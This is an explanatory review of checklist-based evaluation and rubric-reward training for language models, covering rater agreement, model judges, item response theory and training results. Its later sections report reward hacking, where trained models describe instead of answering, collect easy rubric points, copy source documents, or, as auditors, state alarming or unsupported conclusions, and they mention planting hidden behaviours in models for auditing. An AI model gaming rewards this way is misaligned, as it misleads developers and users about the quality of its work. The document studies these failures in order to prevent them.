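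Trained raters can agree more closely than this with 1-to-5 scores. *VideoScore2* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up to the video study with the low kappas, had 15 annotators score videos from 1 to 5 for visual quality, match with the prompt, and physical and common-sense consistency. The annotators first practiced on 30 to 50 videos each and got feedback from reviewers. In two trials of 30 videos, Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.78 and 0.92, much higher agreement than the earlier study found with a three-point scale.

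The alphas are high partly because the videos varied so much in quality, having come from more than 20 generators, from early systems to current ones. Thirty videos is also a small sample. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that 1-to-5 scales are inherently unreliable. The annotators also had a short list of things to look for under each heading, such as distortions or unstable brightness, so a list can evidently guide a score as well as replace it.

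### Model judges

Language models now answer many checklists in place of people, so it matters whether checklists make them better judges. With Lee and colleagues' CheckEval, model judges agreed with one another much more, but they agreed with people only slightly more. Furuhashi and colleagues asked whether a judge needs a checklist for every response. They had each of eight models judge every case ten times without a checklist, then used a checklist only if the ten verdicts varied by more than a set amount. They tested each model with six ways of writing the checklists, for 48 combinations in all.

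The results depended on the task. When the judges picked the better of two responses, selective use made a statistically significant difference in 20 of the 48 combinations. At the usual 5% level, chance would produce only two or three. Using no checklist was also the worst option for six of the eight judges. But when the judges gave scores from 1 to 5, selective use made no significant difference in any combination.

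The lack of improvement in scoring may be due more to the test than to the checklists. Furuhashi and colleagues measured how well the judges matched the 1-to-5 scores that people had given in InFoBench, but the specialists agreed poorly on those scores. The correlation between their scores was only 0.35 for the easy instructions and 0.52 for the hard ones. A judge could easily improve without matching such scores any better. The scoring test also had only 250 responses, compared with 885 pairs in the pairwise test.

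The judges were GPT-4o and seven open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, all of them now outdated. Arnal and colleagues provide a more recent test. They had DeepSeek V4-Pro, a 2026 model, fill in the three EuroExec forms for every response and compared the resulting orders with the experts':

| Form | Tau with one expert | Tau with the experts' average |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist | 0.51 | 0.55 |
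| Scores | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Ranking | 0.47 | 0.54 |

Checklists have almost no advantage here. With any of the three forms, DeepSeek agreed with a single expert more than two experts agreed with each other. Arnal and colleagues warn against concluding that DeepSeek represents experts better than an expert does, because it exaggerated the differences between good and bad models. On the 1-to-5 scores, the gap between the best and worst models was 1.82 points according to DeepSeek and 1.10 according to the experts. But tau measures agreement only on the order of the responses, so exaggerating the differences can't raise it. A more likely explanation for the higher agreement is that DeepSeek makes fewer random errors than one person does.

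DeepSeek exaggerated the differences between models less on the checklist than on the scores. Its gap between the best and worst models was 1.65 times the experts' gap on the scores and 1.4 times on the checklist. DeepSeek was also stricter than the experts on the checklist, giving every model a lower total.

Even a strong AI judge agrees with people less often on vague checklist items. In Wei and colleagues' study, the judge was an AI agent built on DeepSeek V4 that could open files, check a video's length and look at single frames before it answered. It matched people's labels in 92% to more than 99% of cases on questions about the work process, such as whether the agent being judged had joined the clips, and in 94.5% on format. On open-ended qualities, such as whether the video met the request or had a logical plot, it matched them in only 68% to 80%.

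### Agreement and validity

High agreement among raters doesn't prove that a checklist measures quality. Raters can all agree on whether a response has more than 100 words, but length is a poor guide to whether the response is good. Researchers use the term validity for how well a checklist measures what it is meant to measure. Validity is harder to test than agreement because there is no perfect measure of quality to compare the checklist with.

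EuroExec offers some indirect evidence. Each expert's ranking agreed more with their own scores (a tau of 0.77) than with their own checklist (0.67). Checklists made experts more consistent with one another but matched each expert's overall preferences less closely. Defenders of checklists can reply that those preferences are partly the problem, since a confident tone or polished layout may sway an expert who ranks responses as a whole. A useful test would be whether one expert's checklist predicts another expert's ranking better than the first expert's scores do, but Arnal and colleagues compare experts with one another only when both used the same form.

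In Wei and colleagues' study, an AI judge checked videos from nine systems against seven yes-or-no criteria for the finished product, and three people ranked the videos by overall quality. The two methods agreed on the order of 31 of the 36 pairs of systems, but they disagreed near the top. OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5 met 69% of the criteria, more than any other system, but people ranked it third. The system they ranked second met only 58%.

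The researchers had expected yes-or-no labels to have limits, but chose them because people can more easily tell whether a plot has an obvious inconsistency than whether it is "slightly" or "moderately" coherent. They used the labels to find faults and relied on human rankings for the final comparison.

Two tests of the video reward models gave opposite results. On six-second videos, Xu and colleagues' model, which learned from yes-or-no answers, predicted people's preferences in 72.1% of pairs, compared with 54.9% for the earlier model by He and colleagues, which learned from scores. Lian and colleagues tested both models on physical plausibility and deformed figures. On videos from generators outside their training data, the model trained on scores was right 67.1% of the time and the one trained on yes-or-no answers 50.8%, about as good as guessing. The models also differ in other ways,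 and the team behind each test was promoting its own model. But the results don't support the idea that labels with higher agreement always produce the better reward model.

### What a list leaves out

A checklist can omit a requirement in the prompt. The EuroExec question about a German grocery chain required a one-page memo, but none of the eight checklist items covers length. Several require detailed figures, including investment costs for each of five years broken down by component, which would be hard to fit on a page. A response that kept to the requested length could therefore score lower than one that ignored it.

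Checklists can also omit whole categories of criteria. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that theirs cover what the instruction explicitly asks for, but not whether a response is true or harmless.

One remedy is to add items. Xu and colleagues found that their model predicted people's preferences more accurately with more questions. Another remedy is to keep an overall score alongside the checklist, as EuroExec does, so that an expert can still mark down a response for something not on the list. For example, GPT-5.5's answers were far longer than the other models', and experts gave it relatively low scores for communication.

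People can also overlook things when they give overall scores. Furuhashi and colleagues found that many checklist items whose answers had little connection with the human scores closely matched criteria that people had written for the same task. Either those criteria mattered less than their writers believed, or the scorers had overlooked them. Furuhashi and colleagues lean toward the second explanation and suggest that the scores were inconsistent.

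Style and originality are harder to turn into checklist items. Xu and colleagues' list includes "Are the colors beautiful?", which has a yes-or-no answer but leaves each rater to decide what is beautiful. InFoBench has a similar item about whether a questionnaire would be "helpful" to hotel guests. Qin and colleagues call such requirements ambiguous and tried to avoid them in the hard instructions. The question could be whether the colors are bright, which is more specific, but bright colors aren't always beautiful. Originality is even harder, because whoever writes the list would have to anticipate an idea that nobody has had yet. For these qualities, comparing whole responses is probably better, even if raters agree less.

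### The cost of writing and answering lists

Writing a good checklist takes expert time. For InFoBench, one specialist wrote each instruction and its checklist questions, and a second checked them until both were satisfied.

For comparing models, this is mostly a one-time cost, because the same lists work for every new model. Answering the questions can also be cheap. Qin and colleagues estimated the cost of judging five responses to each of 50 instructions:

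| Who answered | Cost | Items that matched the specialists' majority |
|---|---|---|
| Three specialists | $1,416.00 | (the standard) |
| Mechanical Turk workers | $187.50 | 84% |
| GPT-4 | $19.40 | 89% |

GPT-4 was both cheaper and more accurate than the Turk workers. These are the prices of an early version of the model.

Training needs far more prompts than testing, so the time it takes to write checklists matters more. The rankings behind InstructGPT covered about 33,000 prompts. If an expert needed only ten minutes to write a checklist for each, the work would take 5,500 hours, more than it took to grade all of EuroExec. Developers can instead have a model write the checklists or use one checklist for every prompt, but a long shared checklist takes a lot of work to answer. Xu and colleagues' checklist for images has 61 questions, and labeling 48,000 images produced about three million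 answers.

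## Training models on checklist scores

A checklist score can replace the reward model in training a chat model. The reward then measures how many specific requirements a response meets, instead of predicting which response people would prefer. Most research on this kind of training calls the checklists rubrics.

### The training loop

Training on checklists has four steps, and the last three repeat many times:

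1. A person or a language model writes a checklist for each prompt.
2. The chat model generates several responses to the prompt.
3. A model judge answers each item for each response. Programs can answer some items, such as whether a word appears three times, more reliably than a language model can.
4. A formula combines the answers into a reward, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely.

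*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) lists 19 methods of this general type. The algorithm it names most often is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each response with the others to the same prompt. Suppose four emails declining a meeting get checklist scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5. The average is 0.7, so training makes the first email more likely and the last one less likely. GRPO uses only the differences within each group, so having a stricter checklist for one prompt than another does little harm.

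Checklists extend reinforcement learning to tasks where no program can verify the answer, such as giving medical advice. They can also help with tasks where a program can verify the answer, such as mathematics problems. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), checking only the final answer misses faulty reasoning that happens to reach the correct result, and checklist items can penalize that reasoning. The survey also cites work in which combining checklist rewards with program-verified rewards did better than using either alone.

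### Where people remain

People can still write the checklist items. Experts curated the checklists for AdvancedIF, a test of more than 1,600 prompts that Meta describes in *Rubric-Based Benchmarking and Reinforcement Learning for Advancing LLM Instruction Following* (2025).

People can also correct the reward during training. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) train a model against a reward that another language model supplies, and stop once further training no longer brings real improvement. Experts then comment on a small number of new responses, the researchers update the reward, and training continues. The experts therefore spend their time on responses that the current model writes.

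In the most automated versions, a model writes the checklist, sets the weights and judges the responses. People supply the prompts and, in some cases, good answers for the model to use when writing the checklist.

### Checklists and reward models

In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested an automated version called reinforcement learning from checklist feedback. They took 130,000 instructions from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Four small models wrote responses of varying quality. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, then listed the ways responses could fail and gave each item a weight from 0 to 100.

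Although the checklist items were yes-or-no questions, the same large model scored each response from 0 to 100 on every item. It did this 25 times per item, and the researchers averaged the scores. If a program could check the item, they averaged the program's verdict, 0 or 100, with the model's score.

Viswanathan and colleagues generated two responses to each instruction with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model they wanted to improve. They kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one item, marked the response with the higher weighted score as preferred, and trained on these pairs with direct preference optimization. They then repeated the training with other sources of scores:

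| Source of the training scores | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 78.1 | 82.6 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
| Judge, 1 to 5 on four attributes | 80.0 | 80.8 | 52.8 | 38.7 |
| Judge, 0 to 100 without a checklist | 76.1 | 81.5 | 51.0 | 33.4 |
| Skywork reward model | 82.0 | 79.4 | 55.1 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 83.5 | 81.2 | 50.8 | 38.1 |
| Judge with checklists | 84.1 | 84.4 | 54.6 | 37.1 |

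InFoBench and FollowBench measure the percentage of specific requirements that responses meet. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval measure win rates on more general requests, and the AlpacaEval win rates are adjusted for response length.

The fairest comparison is with the 0-to-100 scores without a checklist, because the judge and the number of repeats were the same. Adding checklists improved the result by 8 points on InFoBench and by 3 to 4 points on the other tests. Compared with 1-to-5 scores, checklists did better on three tests and worse on AlpacaEval.

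The paper's title overstates these results. The Skywork reward model beat checklists on both general tests, by more than 4 points on AlpacaEval. Checklists had their clearest advantage on tests that also measure whether responses meet a list of requirements. That skill matters, but a user who asks an open question may also want other things.

When the model wrote checklists from the instruction alone, without sample responses, training on them left the FollowBench score at 82.5, about where it started, though the InFoBench score still rose to 84.3. Sample responses probably help because they reveal mistakes that the chat model is likely to make, whereas a checklist based only on the instruction may mostly repeat it.

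Judging took a lot of computing time, 92 hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips with 25 scores per item. Using five scores per item cut this to 40 hours and kept much of the benefit, although the gains on FollowBench became less consistent. Checklist scores were also poor at recognizing safer responses, with 71.4% accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench, compared with 93.0% for Skywork. Viswanathan and colleagues don't recommend their method as a substitute for safety training.

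### Rubrics as Rewards

In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal, Wang and colleagues at the data company Scale AI used checklist scores directly as rewards in GRPO. They collected about 20,000 medical prompts and about 20,000 science prompts. OpenAI models wrote a checklist for each prompt, guided by a reference answer. One medical question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient whose blood is too acidic. Its checklist includes the right formula, a safe dose for the first four hours, and the reason for not correcting the whole deficit at once.

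The chat model, Qwen2.5-7B, generated 16 responses to each prompt, and GPT-4o mini judged them. Gunjal and colleagues tried two ways of scoring responses with the checklist. In the first, the judge answered each item yes or no, and the score was the weighted share of items met. Essential items had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and avoiding a common mistake 0.9. In the second, the judge read the whole checklist and gave the response a single score from 1 to 10.

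The single score worked better overall. Compared with a 1-to-10 score given without a checklist, it produced relative improvements of up to 31% on HealthBench, the test with physician-written checklists, and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. One general checklist for all prompts did worse than a separate checklist for each prompt.

A smaller experiment shows where the improvement came from. Gunjal and colleagues trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others. In every row below, the reward was a single score from 1 to 10. The rows differ only in the information the judge received.

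| What the judge saw besides the prompt and response | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9 |
| A reference answer | 31.7 |
| A model's checklist, written without a reference answer | 32.0 |
| A model's checklist, written with a reference answer | 35.9 |
| The physicians' checklist | 34.8 |

A reference answer and a checklist each added about 8 points, and a checklist based on a reference answer added 12. Specific information about what a good answer contains seems to have mattered more to the judge's performance than the scale did. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence against asking a judge for a score without guidance, but weak evidence against 1-to-10 scores. Physicians' checklists were no better than those written by a model that could see a good answer.

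GPT-4o mini was the judge in both training and testing, so a chat model that learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses would also do well on the test. The gain on GPQA-Diamond is more reliable evidence because those questions have known answers, but it is much smaller.

Checklists also made the choice of judge less important. Models trained with various judges scored between 25.0% and 27.9% when the judges had checklists, and between 22.0% and 25.4% when they didn't. The importance labels did not help. In another test, training without them gave a score of 38.8%, and training with them gave 37.2%.

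### Later methods

A fixed checklist becomes less useful as a model improves, because more of its responses meet every item. Shan and Shao describe several newer methods that rewrite the items or retrain the judge during training. *MetaRubric* (2026), for example, revises items and their weights in response to the chat model's mistakes, and is designed to preserve the original list's purpose. Shan and Shao warn that when the checklist and the chat model change together, the items can drift from their purpose.

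Meta has also tried training models without written checklist items. In *Unified Post-Training via On-Policy-Trained Language Model as a Reward Model*, a language model reasons about each response before giving the reward, and Meta also trains this judge with reinforcement learning. The judge can apply its own criteria, but developers then have no checklist to read and correct.

Researchers at Scale AI, Meta, Microsoft and Tencent have published work on checklist training. Their papers show strong interest in the method, but not that the companies use it to train their products.

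### Problems with adding up items

With a weighted sum, a response can make up for failing a critical item by meeting easy ones, as with the polite email that never declines the meeting. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that a model can learn to collect the easy points, and proposes grouping items so that a response earns credit for a group only if it meets every item in it.

A sum also ignores connections between checklist items. If a response misidentifies an illness, it makes little sense to give it credit for explaining the treatment of that illness. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) represents these connections as a graph and uses them to compute the reward.

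Finally, a sum counts easy and hard items equally unless someone gives them different weights. Two responses that each meet four of five equally weighted items both score 0.8, even if one misses the easiest item and the other the hardest.

### Item response theory

Item response theory is a branch of statistics for analyzing exams. It estimates a student's ability from which questions the student got right, not just how many. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) applies it to checklists, treating responses as students and checklist items as questions.

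Each item has two parameters. Its difficulty, b, is the quality at which a response has an even chance of meeting it. Its discrimination, a, determines how sharply that chance rises as quality improves. For a response of quality z, the formula is

P(response meets the item) = Φ(a × (z − b))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. If a is 1 and b is 0, a response of quality 0 has a 50% chance of meeting the item, and one of quality 1 has an 84% chance.

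The method estimates the quality, z, from the judge's answers. For each possible z, it multiplies together the probabilities of those answers, then multiplies the result by a bell curve centered on 0, which keeps a few answers from producing an extreme estimate. The reward is the z with the highest product.

Suppose a checklist has two items, each with a discrimination of 1, and the bell curve has a standard deviation of 1. Each response meets one item, so a plain sum would give every response 0.5.

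| Difficulty of the two items | Reward for meeting only the easier item | Reward for meeting only the harder item |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| −2 and 0 | −0.4 | −0.6 |

Unexpected checklist answers affect the reward more, whether they are good or bad. In the first row, the response that met the harder item gets the higher reward, because a mediocre response would be unlikely to meet an item with a difficulty of 2. In the second row, the response that met the harder item gets the lower reward, because it missed an item with a difficulty of −2, which even a mediocre response should have met.

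Sina's *用IRT测验理论给AI打分* (2026), a Chinese news report on the method, gives an example with five items. A response that misses only the hardest item gets a reward of 1.00, and one that misses only the easiest gets 1.61. The report says this is because passing harder items shows higher quality, but the second row shows that the method doesn't always work this way.

Yazdani and colleagues use a small neural network to predict each item's difficulty and discrimination from the text of the prompt and the item. They update the network during training, since items that were hard for the chat model at first may become easy.

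With Qwen3.5-4B as the chat model and GPT-5.5 as the judge, the method raised the average share of checklist items met on four datasets to 75.1%, compared with 73.4% for a weighted sum. Each figure comes from one training run. With two other chat models, the two methods scored within 0.2 points of each other, so the improvement may not hold for other models. The models trained with the new method wrote shorter responses in every case.

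The reduction in judging may be more useful. Between 52% and 80% of the time, an item got the same answer for every response to a prompt, so it gave little information about which response was better. Yazdani and colleagues use their model to pick the items that should give the most information about the current responses. The chat model did about as well with only half of the items judged as it did with a weighted sum of all of them. Each training step took 24% to 29% less time than it did when every item was judged.

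The method assumes that all items measure one underlying quality and that a better response is more likely to meet each of them. These assumptions don't fit a checklist that asks for both a thorough explanation and fewer than 100 words. The method also can't correct every kind of judging error. When the researchers simulated a judge that was too lenient with long responses, counting the items met gave slightly more accurate rewards than the method did.

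### Meeting the items without improving

Viswanathan and colleagues found reward hacking in their first experiments. Their model sometimes described a response instead of writing it, because an overview can mention every item on the checklist. They added the same maximum-weight item to every checklist to check whether the response directly addressed the request, without irrelevant material and in a suitable tone.

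*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two causes of reward hacking. The judge may give credit for items that the response doesn't meet, or the response may meet every item but get worse in ways the list doesn't cover, such as by adding irrelevant or inaccurate details. The study found the second problem even with strong judges. These judges gave the trained model higher checklist scores than the original model, but judges of the same class preferred the original when they compared responses without the checklist. Stronger judging of the items reduced this preference but didn't eliminate it.

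*Rubric Dropout* (2026) measures how lenient the training judge is. Every 20 training steps, that judge and a stronger one from another developer grade the same responses to new prompts. If the training judge's average score is 0.80 and the stronger judge's is 0.65, the gap is 0.15. A gap that grows during training suggests that the chat model is learning to write responses that the training judge wrongly accepts. The study also tracks the share of checklist items that the training judge accepts and the stronger judge rejects. Both measures are estimates, because the stronger judge can make mistakes too.

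The study's remedy is to leave out a random part of the checklist at each step, which makes it harder for the chat model to adapt to one fixed list. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead looks for faults in the checklists and repairs them before training starts. The two approaches can work together.

Some remedies meant to stop models from exploiting a reward make the problem worse. In *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer*, Nagori (2026) trained models to answer questions using retrieved documents. The rewards were simple measures of wording that stood in for a judge's criteria, and the models learned to copy from the documents. The copying rate reached 0.99 with a common remedy, a penalty for bad formatting, compared with 0.27 when a different remedy was used alone. On a set of medical questions, the trained models stated the right answer 21% of the time, down from 51% before training. A judge without the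 correct answers would still have rated the copied text as highly faithful to the documents. These rewards weren't checklists, but a checklist item such as "Does the answer use the source?" could encourage the same behavior.

### Meta's expert-aligned rubrics

Meta researchers found a similar problem in academic writing. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) removed one section from published computer science papers and had models write a replacement of about the same length. Model judges preferred the replacement to the expert's original in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on which models wrote and judged. When the judges used a standard rubric that a model had written for the section, the replacement scored higher every time.

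The checklists named the claims, methods and results that a section should mention. A model could satisfy them by squeezing the whole paper into its introduction, while the expert lost points for leaving details to later sections. The checklists therefore strengthened the judges' preference for model-written text.

These results count as errors only if the experts' sections were better. Li and colleagues assume they were, which is reasonable for carefully chosen papers but won't be true of every section.

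They respond by revising the instructions for writing rubrics. One model receives the current instructions, the scores they lead to and examples where the model's section beat the expert's. It then rewrites the instructions so that the rubrics favor the expert's section for its quality, not for superficial signs of who wrote it. The researchers used 52 sections from 13 papers, five of which they kept for validation. On those five, the expert's sections went from scoring an average of 4.2 points below the model's to 2.76 points above. The new rubrics reward a section for choosing its details carefully and not covering the rest of the paper.

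Li and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-27B on the new rubrics, wrote another set to target its remaining weaknesses, and trained it again. On a third set, kept for testing, its score rose from 8.4 to 9.6, on a scale where the expert's writing gets 10. Claude Opus 5.5 also got 9.6. A fairly small model can therefore be trained to match a much stronger one on these rubrics, but the third set came from the same procedure as the first two and may miss the same flaws.

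In a small human test, the researchers compared sections for their own papers without knowing which model had written each one. They preferred the trained model to the original Qwen model 16 times out of 18, and 19 times out of 20 in a similar test with stories. Margins this large are unlikely to be luck. But the judges had designed the method themselves, and they compared the trained model only with the original, not with the experts or the best available models.

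When Meta first published the work in September 2026, one of the researchers, Jason Weston, wrote that they had "solved the AI slop problem", meaning fluent but poor AI writing. Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) pointed out that the claim rested on these 38 judgments and that nobody outside Meta had tested the method. The results for Wikipedia articles also count against the claim, since training raised the model's score only from 2.7 to 4.0, while GPT-5.6 got 8.9. Li and colleagues partly blame the judge they used in training. In a separate test, they found that even with the improved rubrics, a weak judge could prefer model-written stories and articles to the human originals.

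### Absolute and pairwise rewards

A reward based on comparing responses may be harder to exploit than one based on judging each response alone. Rosu and Wang (2026) tested both at Anthropic in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*. They were training an auditor model to question another model and find out whether it behaves in harmful or unintended ways.

They first tried two absolute rewards, which they call pointwise. One scored how concerning the auditor's findings were. The other was a yes-or-no reward for investigations of models in which the researchers had planted a hidden behavior. The auditor learned to exploit both, by producing alarming findings or by stating conclusions it hadn't established.

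Rosu and Wang then had a judge compare two investigations of the same model in the same scenario. This reward was more robust than absolute scores, probably in part because a dramatic but unsupported conclusion looks weaker next to an investigation with real evidence.

The experiment shows that a yes-or-no reward can fail despite being simple, but not that a detailed checklist would fail in the same way, since neither absolute reward was one. Training by comparison also required a way to prevent false alarms, because an auditor trained only on models with planted behaviors has no incentive to report that a model has none. Rosu and Wang therefore had to include models without planted behaviors, which made up half of the training in their best version. That version, built on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, scored 99.6 on a measure of avoiding false alarms and 72.7 for audit quality, compared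 with 68.0 for audit quality from the larger Claude Opus 4.6.
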